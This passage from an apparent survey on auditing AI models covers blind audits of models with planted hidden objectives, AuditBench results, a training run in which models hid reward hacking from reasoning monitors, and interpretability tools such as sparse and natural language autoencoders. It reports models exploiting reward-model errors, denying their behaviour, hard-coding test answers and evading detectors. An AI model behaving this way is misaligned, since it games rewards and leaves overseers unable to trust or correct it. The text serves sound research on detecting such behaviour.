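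Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing leakage would make concept models useless for most real tasks. Labelling concepts is expensive, nobody can foresee every concept that will matter, and automatically generated lists have gaps too. If the list is incomplete, a model restricted to it can't be accurate. The paper therefore defends "benign leakage", in which each representation has a part for the concept and a residual part for everything else. The residual parts together, $R$, should supply what the list lacks:

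$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Information about each listed concept should stay in that concept's own part, so a person can correct it without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers the model gives when every listed concept is set to its true value.

The main experiment used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model with 500 extra unlabelled channels identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model with minimal leakage. It detected the listed concepts almost equally well and seemed to use them in a similar way. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs. Two versions of the minimal-leakage model shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the penalty shared 2.0 with the minimal-leakage one. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models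 stop responding to corrections when the list is incomplete, but found that the penalty restored the response.

This is good evidence that leakage need not prevent people from correcting a model, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the model's answers. Hundreds of inputs with small weights may jointly decide many cases even if five others have the largest weights, and the unlabelled channels probably supplied much of the extra accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list can't fully explain predictions in any model. But if a model passes on only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts do determine its answer, even when the answer is wrong. They can't explain the correct answer, but that matters less to an auditor than why the model gave its answer.

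The extra information doesn't always help, either. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment, none of the three designs that can use information beyond the list beat an ordinary neural network, even with every listed concept corrected. A probe could read the unfamiliar foot shapes from one model's internal representation with 99% accuracy, but the model's final stage made little use of them. Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiment tested the models on species they had seen in training, which may be why the unlisted information was more useful there.

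An auditor who thinks all leakage is unacceptable should require the model to pass on only yes-or-no concepts and accept the loss of accuracy. The audit can then focus on whether the list is appropriate and whether the model detects each concept correctly. This suits decisions that someone must be able to justify in full, such as refusing a loan. But more errors also harm people, and a very incomplete list may make the model too inaccurate to use.

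An auditor who accepts benign leakage should treat the listed concepts as a partial explanation and audit the rest of the information too. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts that violate fairness or privacy, but sets the problem aside because other neural networks have it too. An auditor can't do the same, because in a hiring model that lists "skills" and "experience", the unlabelled channels could carry information about gender.

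The two sides agree more on design than in their conclusions. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate channel for useful information that isn't on the list, which would keep that information out of the named scores. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition also requires a separable part for each concept. For an audit, a separate channel is much better than information hidden in a score called "experience", because the auditor can examine it. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may come to depend on such a channel and bypass its concepts. To check for this, an auditor can replace the channel's contents with their average and count how many decisions change. If many do, the auditor should train probes on the channel for gender, race and the other traits of concern, then test whether changing what the probes detect changes the decisions.

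## Testing audits on models with planted secrets

Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by training a model to misbehave in a way they have chosen, then checking whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. They can't measure this in an ordinary audit because nobody knows beforehand what there is to find.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

Sometimes a behaviour is hidden only because nobody looked for it. An audit limited to race and gender, for example, would miss the penalty for disabled candidates. A longer list of concepts or an open-ended search would reveal it.

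Information can also travel under another concept's name, which is leakage.

Finally, somebody may have trained the model to deny what it does. Adding the behaviour to the list then achieves little if auditors test for it only by asking the model.

Experiments with planted secrets usually combine two problems: the auditors have no list that names the behaviour, and the model denies it when asked.

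### One secret and four teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a secret in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement and scores each reply. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to replies that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained Claude on made-up documents that described all 52 errors, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

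The model began to exploit the other five too, along with new errors it had just read about in a news article in its prompt. The researchers concluded that they had planted a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just 47 separate habits. They also trained the model not to reveal this aim.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list more than 90% of the errors.

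| Team | What it could use | What led it to the secret | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, training data, sparse autoencoders | Features active on a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Odd replies, forced openings and features, in combination | 31 |
| 3 | The model and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Forced openings that produced mentions of reward models, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
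| 4 | Queries only | Never found it | More than 70 |

In a forced opening, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. When those words were the start of private notes about what not to mention, 11% of the continuations referred to reward models or the training method that uses them.

The three successful teams had access to the training data, unlike Team 4. Only one in 10,000 documents in their main data sample discussed the invented errors, but a team that found one of these documents could learn about the rest of the errors by reading on or by asking the model. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the planted behaviours, and it could not rule out that somebody had trained the model in each habit separately.

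Team 4 came close when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10 and got an average answer of 8.5. But sycophancy usually means flattering users or agreeing with them, and this model was doing what a reward model would rate highly, which was sometimes worse for users. An auditor checking for sycophancy under the usual definition could have recorded a finding without learning why the model behaved this way.

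Team 1's speed may not be strong evidence for sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to name. The features may have served mainly as a convenient way to search the data. When Marks and colleagues later put the team's sentence into an ordinary search engine that matches texts by meaning, one of the telltale documents came up 20th. However, the features also led to the documents when the search started from examples of the behaviour itself, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate, and text search usually failed at this. The researchers conclude that such tools can help in principle, but that showing they help in practice would take more blind experiments.

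Four teams of different sizes can't settle much. The researchers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but they split it in two after an auditor in New York solved the puzzle before most colleagues in California were awake. Team 3 found the documents slightly sooner than it would have through its keyword search, because it noticed a fictional name that was overused in the text, which a language model had written. Team 4's failure doesn't prove that queries are never enough, because Team 3 got its clues from queries alone, and anyone who knew what to ask about could get a full description of the invented errors from the audited model.

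The training documents also made the audit easier than a real one. They explained what was wrong with the model, and real training data may contain no such explanation. They probably made the model more likely to reveal its secret, too. With an empty prompt, 2.4% of its output revealed something about the invented errors.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

A person can search a model for its planted secret only once, because afterwards they know the secret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat the investigation thousands of times.

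The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then applied either milder or stricter training against confessing, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Before the training against confessing, models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned from conversations on about 9%. In the first version of the benchmark, the stricter training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

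The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times in each of the 13 configurations. It could hold ordinary conversations with the model in all of them and had an extra tool in 12. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
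|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, writing the user's messages, or forced openings | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri's ready-made scenarios | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

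In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for conversation alone. The table uses figures from the current version of the paper, for which they corrected an error in some of the training data and reran the experiments.

The large gains came from varying the prompts. The agent did no better using the three prompting tools on its own than it did by chatting. The same tools worked on more than half of the attempts when a helper model wrote up to 100 different prompts at a time.

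Tools that read or alter activations did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

Success rates varied widely depending on how a model acquired its secret, which the averages don't show. Continuing plain text with varied prompts succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse. Nobody knows which kind of model a naturally occurring problem would resemble, so an auditor shouldn't quote 58% as the tool's general success rate.

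The scoring is also generous in that it counts a run with one correct guess and nine false accusations as a full success. An auditor who gave a client such a report would have to explain which of the ten allegations to believe.

### Scenarios built for a different list

The agent did slightly worse with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing a model in many scenarios, than with conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's first version, with its 106 ready-made instructions, on every model. They then gave the agent summaries of the 50 conversations that a judging model found most concerning or bizarre.

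Most of those instructions give a model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. A model that secretly becomes more and more peppy, or promotes itself when summarising a text, may not get a chance to do so in such a scenario. Selecting the most alarming conversations may then have removed mild behaviours that did appear, although the researchers didn't test this.

The effect of Petri's summaries differed between behaviours. One group of models defers to users who are wrong, which can take several exchanges to show. The agent identified this in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. Another group withholds information from users who might harm animals. The agent identified this in 60 of 64 runs by conversation, but in only 37 with the summaries.

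The summaries also changed what the agent looked for, replacing a more open search with ideas from Petri. After reading them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. This is a reason to check what Petri's default instructions cover before relying on them, though it doesn't count against using Petri with instructions written for the specific audit.

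### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Several tools produced good evidence that didn't lead the agent to the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Some of the gap arose because the agent never used the plain-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the agent could force the opening of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

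Other tools misled the agent. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, its outputs often described faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. A model's output is therefore weak evidence by itself, whether it confirms or denies a fault.

In the most instructive failures, the agent had useful evidence but did not name the behaviour correctly. One model writes programs that pass tests by containing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Its sparse autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which points almost directly at the behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed it. For the increasingly peppy model, Petri's summaries plainly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent classified it as sycophancy, a concept it already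 knew. People who label unfamiliar patterns can make the same mistake, so an auditor should keep the original observations alongside the names.

Tools helped the agent audit a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when someone brings up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in eight when it had sparse autoencoder features about governance and regulation. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language raised the count to 14, and two of the varied-prompt tools raised it to 15. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so all of these results may be somewhat inflated.

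The other case is the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, apparently because its training conversations included such users. The agent followed this lead and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. A caption in the blog post credits sparse autoencoders with a success on this behaviour, but according to the paper, no tool that works on activations helped.

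### An accidental lesson in silence

A model can also learn to stop mentioning something without anyone intending it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

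Reward hacking was already on Google's list of concerns, but an auditor who checked for it only by reading the model's reasoning would have reported a large improvement as the problem grew. That auditor would have missed about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and 36 at the end. The analysts caught this because they also examined the solutions. For each concept on a list, an auditor should look for a second source of evidence that the model's training has not put pressure on.

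The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the case doesn't show that reading a model's reasoning is useless. It also can't show that the model meant to deceive anyone, because a penalty on certain words can make them rarer without any intent to deceive. Nor does it give an estimate of what lies outside the list, because Google had to recognise silent shortcuts in the solutions to count them, and both percentages would miss any kind of shortcut that its checks didn't cover.

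Developers can also train models to evade detectors for chosen concepts, so an auditor should ask whether any detector used in the audit was also used in training the model.

### The benchmark has a list too

The main limit of these experiments is that the researchers chose the secrets. If a behaviour $b$ makes up a share $w_b$ of a benchmark and the auditor finds it with probability $p_b$, the auditor's score is

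$$\text{score} = \sum_b w_b\, p_b$$

AuditBench gives its 14 behaviours equal weight. A different choice of behaviours could change the ranking of the tools as well as their scores. For example, Petri's summaries had opposite effects on two of the behaviours.

| Hypothetical benchmark | Conversation alone | With Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Half deference to users, half animal welfare | 60% | 61% |
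| One-third deference, two-thirds animal welfare | 71% | 60% |
| Two-thirds deference, one-third animal welfare | 49% | 62% |

The agent, the tools and the models are the same in every row. Only the list has changed.

At least five of AuditBench's 14 behaviours concern AI research or policy, including the scepticism about regulation and a habit of inventing citations on AI safety. None of the 14 concerns how a model treats people of different races, genders or castes, or people with disabilities. The list may suit researchers who worry about misaligned AI, but a 58% success rate on it doesn't show whether the same tool would uncover the caste bias that Vedula and colleagues measured. AuditBench's researchers also developed their tools on six of the 14 behaviours, so the tools may work less well on behaviours nobody anticipated.

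Such a score can leave out real defects that nobody planted. After the first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 records of the agent's investigations for anything odd that they had not planted. They found that some models continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the records, almost all from models with the stricter training against confession. The cause was the error in the training data that they later corrected. The agent could earn no points for reporting this defect because the answer key contained only the planted behaviours.

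Planted secrets may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal representations, which can leave clear traces, while a problem that emerges from many influences may be more diffuse. But a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. The success rates could therefore overstate or understate how often an audit of a current model would succeed.

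These experiments still let researchers count an audit's failures, which an ordinary audit doesn't. The agent never saw the list of 14, so each success also shows that an open-ended investigation can find a behaviour the agent wasn't told to look for. Auditors could make the evidence more relevant to their own work by asking people outside the team, including people at risk from the system, to choose what to plant. They should also include some unaltered copies of the model to check whether auditors report secrets that aren't there.

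## Letting the model supply the concepts

AuditBench's agent had to guess what each model's secret might be, and it sometimes settled on a familiar concept, such as sycophancy. An auditor can instead extract patterns from the model's activations and then decide which ones to test. Sparse autoencoders present these patterns as a long list of features, and natural language autoencoders present them as sentences. People still make choices when they use these tools, but those choices are harder to see than a written list of concepts.

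### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to copy a model's activations using only a few building blocks at a time. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design.

1. The auditor runs a large collection of texts through the model and records the activations $x$ at one layer.
2. An encoder turns $x$ into a list of values $z_1, \dots, z_M$, one for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary may contain more features than $x$ has numbers, but nearly all the values are zero for any one text.
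3. A decoder rebuilds the activations. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$, and the copy is $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $b$ is the same for every text.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the error in the copy, and the second is a penalty for using features. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a feature with a value of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used this version on GPT-2, an early language model, with 16,384 features and at most 64 active at once.

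The loss has no term for meaning, but features are often meaningful, probably because a collection of texts covers many subjects and a single sentence covers only a few. For example, one feature in a language model responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

Nobody can read 16,384 features, so the auditor has to narrow them down. For example, if a hiring model has accepted or rejected 10,000 applications, the auditor selects the features whose values best predict rejection. A language model then reads applications in which a selected feature is strong, compares them with applications in which it is weak, and describes what the first set has in common.

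Researchers score a description by how well it predicts the feature's behaviour. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a description of up to 20 words after seeing extracts from ten documents. The same model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature responds to each of 50 documents. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

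### Better for searching than for testing

Peng and colleagues describe two large comparisons in which SAEs did badly against simpler methods. The first tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In the second, which covered 500 concepts, an SAE was worse at detecting the concepts than four simpler methods, one of which was asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. Prompting also worked better than an SAE for making a model's replies express a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

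The detection result arises because an SAE's copy contains less information than the original activations, which puts a classifier that works from the copy at a disadvantage. An auditor who already wants to know about gender should therefore train an ordinary probe.

In all these tasks, the researchers named the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for a different job, finding concepts that nobody named. They call a concept "unknown" when researchers don't know that it matters for the question they are studying, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may not know that surprise predicts which headlines people click on. A probe can test that idea once somebody has it, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidates to try.

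In one study they describe, researchers did this with news headlines. They trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. Its features included protests, economic inequality, Hollywood and cats. The researchers kept the features that predicted how much readers engaged with a headline, and a language model turned each one into a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this get more engagement". More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than of those from word counts, topic models or asking a language model for ideas. People who rated the hypotheses also found them more helpful.

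Another study searched the preference data that developers use to train chatbots, in which people choose between two replies. People chose toxic replies unusually often and usually rejected replies that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer listing concepts to check the data for might well have included toxicity, but would have had little reason to include sustainability.

The auditor doesn't have to trust the SAE that suggested a concept. Once the concept has a name, people or a language model can label the texts for it directly, without using the SAE's activations, and the auditor can test whether those labels predict the outcome. If the "sustainability" feature missed half the replies about sustainability, labelling would correct the error before it reached the report. An unreliable feature does more damage in detection, because there the feature's output is the final result.

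The auditor needs fresh texts for this check because, among thousands of features, some will by chance seem to predict rejection. The auditor should also rewrite some applications to add or remove the concept, because a feature can predict rejection without affecting the model's decision.

The division between known and unknown concepts fits these results, but it doesn't explain every failure. SAE features gave AuditBench's agent little help, even though nobody had told it which behaviours to look for. This is possibly because the headline and preference studies had an outcome to rank the features by, while the agent had to decide for itself which ones looked suspicious. An SAE is more useful to an auditor with thousands of recorded decisions than to one with only a vague worry about a model.

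### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic researchers have replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations $h$ at one token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short text $t$ about them. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to produce the original activations. Training reduces the average error

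$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(t) \rVert_2^2$$

where $R(t)$ is the reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it, so training favours texts that contain a lot of information about the activations. To report how well this works, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activations, $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

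A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The finished natural language autoencoders (NLAs) scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers checked for one by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

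NLAs have already revealed a problem that auditors were unlikely to have thought to check for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's texts kept mentioning Russian long before the model replied, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

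The researchers also tested NLAs on the model that Marks and colleagues had secretly trained to do whatever reward models score highly. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, discovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA then described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected this habit with the model's other odd habits.

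This is an improvement on a hard task, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits it found. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about reward models' errors, an ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

The choice of layer also made the test easier than a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on this model had located a feature for bias in reward models. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the problem wouldn't know which layer to read.

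### Invented details and the cost of reading

NLAs produce some false explanations. One was that a prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, included a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of this kind may not solve the problem.

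An auditor can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but has no text to check for a claim about what the model is representing, such as an intention to mislead a grader. Anthropic therefore tries to confirm this second kind of claim by another method before fully trusting it.

Computing needs limit how much an auditor can read. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens for each token it reads, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Somebody has to decide which passages to read, and can miss the evidence by choosing poorly.

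That seems to have happened when the researchers measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 registered that it was being tested. They read 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected this awareness less often than the model's written reasoning mentioned it, apparently because the samples usually missed the relevant passage. In a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, the NLA's texts showed signs of awareness in 16% of cases, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations.

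To get these percentages, the researchers had to define what counted as a sign of awareness. They mainly struggled to separate texts that referred to a test from texts that only described a task's format, such as multiple choice. They wrote instructions for a grading model and compared its labels with those of two people. Like a concept that an auditor writes down in advance, one that comes from the model needs a definition and a labeller before anyone can count it.

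### How the settings change the list

Two auditors can train SAEs on the same model and get different lists of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in the other, and counted it as shared if the pair's encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them.

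Overlap between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once, and it increased with longer training. SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest values were less consistent than those that penalize each active feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

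Reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, can hide this instability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Only 2% of the features from the 5-million-token SAE closely matched features from the largest run, compared with 29% from the 50-million-token SAE. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the largest run did. An auditor who reports only reconstruction accuracy hasn't shown that another team would find the same concepts.

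The instability may matter less than it seems from these percentages. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different seeds, and a typical feature from one SAE reappeared in about three-quarters of the others. Removing the features that almost always reappeared damaged the copy far more than removing four times as many of those that almost never did. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that each SAE was dividing up the same information differently.

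But a feature that contributes little on average can still be important in an audit. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and a concept that concerns a small group of people will also be rare. Paulo and Belrose found that some features without a counterpart had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An auditor should therefore train several SAEs, prioritize the features that recur, and keep the others as leads that need more evidence.

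### Why rare concepts are easy to miss

The choice of training texts may matter even more than the seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared several settings and found that the dataset affected the features most. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation. They suppose that a model's representations are made up of a fixed set of basic concepts, and prove that an SAE with a suitable level of sparsity recovers the most common ones first. If concept $i$ appears in a share $p_i$ of the training texts, an SAE with room for $m$ features recovers it whenever

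$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Here the concepts are in order from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all concepts after the first $m$. A larger dictionary makes this sum smaller, so the guarantee extends to rarer concepts.

Their experiments on two large embedding models support the theory. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries also appeared in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older statistical method, the overlap was at most 15%. These figures are good evidence that SAEs find features that persist across training runs, at least for common concepts.

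They are less reassuring for someone looking for a rare one. If one résumé in 1,000 mentions a disability, an SAE trained on those résumés may have no feature for it. The auditor could add more résumés that mention disabilities, but only after thinking of disability. This kind of search is therefore best at finding common patterns that nobody thought of, and it shouldn't replace a list of small groups who may be at risk.

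### Selecting features

Someone also decides which outcome a feature must predict to count as interesting. The headline study selected features that predicted engagement, but a publisher worried about accuracy would have selected different ones. In an audit, the outcome might be a rejection, a complaint or a wrong answer, and each would produce a different shortlist of features.

The ranking rule matters even when the outcome stays the same. Suppose a hiring model invites about half of all applicants. One feature appears in half the applications and lowers the invitation rate by four percentage points. Another appears in 1% of them and lowers it by 15 points. For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share $p$ of cases and changes the rate by $\Delta$, the correlation with the decision has size

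$$r = \Delta \, \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the overall invitation rate. That gives 0.04 for the first feature and 0.03 for the second. An auditor who ranks features by correlation puts the small, widespread effect above the large effect on a few people. Ranking by the size of the gap reverses the order, but it also brings up more flukes, because gaps in small groups vary more by chance.

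Researchers may also discard features that make no sense to them. *Sparse Readout Prism*, a 2026 paper on how features contribute to a language model's choice of words, reports that in a prompt about a jury, a feature for "happy" and "happily" slightly raised the score for "guilty". The audit didn't count the feature as relevant, since happiness has little to do with a verdict. That was reasonable for judging whether the explanation fitted the prompt, but an auditor searching for unexpected influences should keep such a feature and test it, because a shortlist of sensible-looking features may only repeat what the auditor already believed.

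### Names from a language model

A language model usually supplies the names, and it can also supply a list of concepts from scratch. A language model plays this role for NLAs too. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote thousands of summaries for the verbaliser to imitate. Researchers instructed it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read each text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this inevitably introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with headings, persisted through the rest of training.

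*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) measured how often such names fit. Its concepts came from a model that learns its own bottleneck, not from an SAE, but they were named in a similar way. One language model proposed a name from the words and phrases that most activated a concept, and another reviewed it. The researchers then had an automated auditor check 300 of these names, 100 each from systems that classify emotions, news and toxic comments. The auditor rated, from 1 to 5, whether the evidence for each name was coherent and supported the name, and whether the name was specific enough. It rated each name three times, and the researchers used the majority result.

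The strict standard required scores of at least 4 for support and coherence and at least 3 for specificity, and 65% of the names met it. Under a looser standard, which ignored specificity and accepted a 3 for coherence, 71.3% passed. At the strict rate, an auditor with a shortlist of 20 concepts should expect about seven doubtful names. Some of the names that failed would have misled an audit.

| Name | What the evidence contained |
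|---|---|
| Politics | Mostly sport and injuries, including "Champions League" and "Manchester United" |
| Oil | Oil prices, but also welfare protests, power shortages and an airport collapse |
| Possessive noun phrase / anti-Muslim sentiment | Mostly crude sexual language |
| Negative moral character / thank | Several messages of thanks |

Toxicity had the lowest pass rate, 62%, and its ratings were the least consistent across the three rounds. No person rated the names, so the test may also have been too lenient or too strict throughout. Many of the failed names were partly right, and Ranjbar and colleagues treat all of them as descriptions for people to inspect.

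A plausible name isn't evidence that the model learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs gave plausible descriptions of untrained networks with random weights. As a control, an auditor can run the whole naming procedure on such a network. If the resulting names are equally convincing, the names from the trained model deserve little trust. As a second control, the auditor can show people the evidence without the name and ask what they would call it.

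### Concepts that have no name

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so understanding AI will require new words. They point to the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. People had no word for whatever general pattern led to the move.

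People can sometimes learn such concepts. In one study, four top chess grandmasters learned unfamiliar strategic concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero.

Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would help keep researchers from seeing what they expect to see. In 2017 OpenAI found a network unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentiment$_M$", with $M$ for machine, would remind readers that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same caution would apply to a feature that an auditor might call "anti-Muslim sentiment" or "deception".

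Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may always be enough to describe a machine's concept at length, but argue that such a description would be too cumbersome to use. For example, people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats. They also disagree with the objection that machines' concepts will move closer to ours as models improve, because they think a system with superhuman abilities is likely to have more concepts that people lack.

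NLAs, which came later, provide some evidence for the first objection. Their texts are in ordinary language, and the reconstructor can recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations from them. The researchers warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, which could explain the rest, but the tool may also just be imperfect. The premise that machines have concepts for which people need new words is therefore plausible, and the chess study supports it, but nobody knows how many such concepts matter in an audit.

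### Accountability in an unfamiliar vocabulary

New words help specialists more than they help the public. Suppose a hiring model relies on a pattern that nobody can describe well, and its auditors call it M17. A rejected applicant who learns that their application scored high on M17 has nothing to dispute. A regulator won't find M17 in a statute that prohibits discrimination by religion, age or disability. The company's experts may be the only people who can say what the term covers, and an SAE trained with a different seed might not contain it. An employment tribunal couldn't ask every applicant to study M17 the way four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts.

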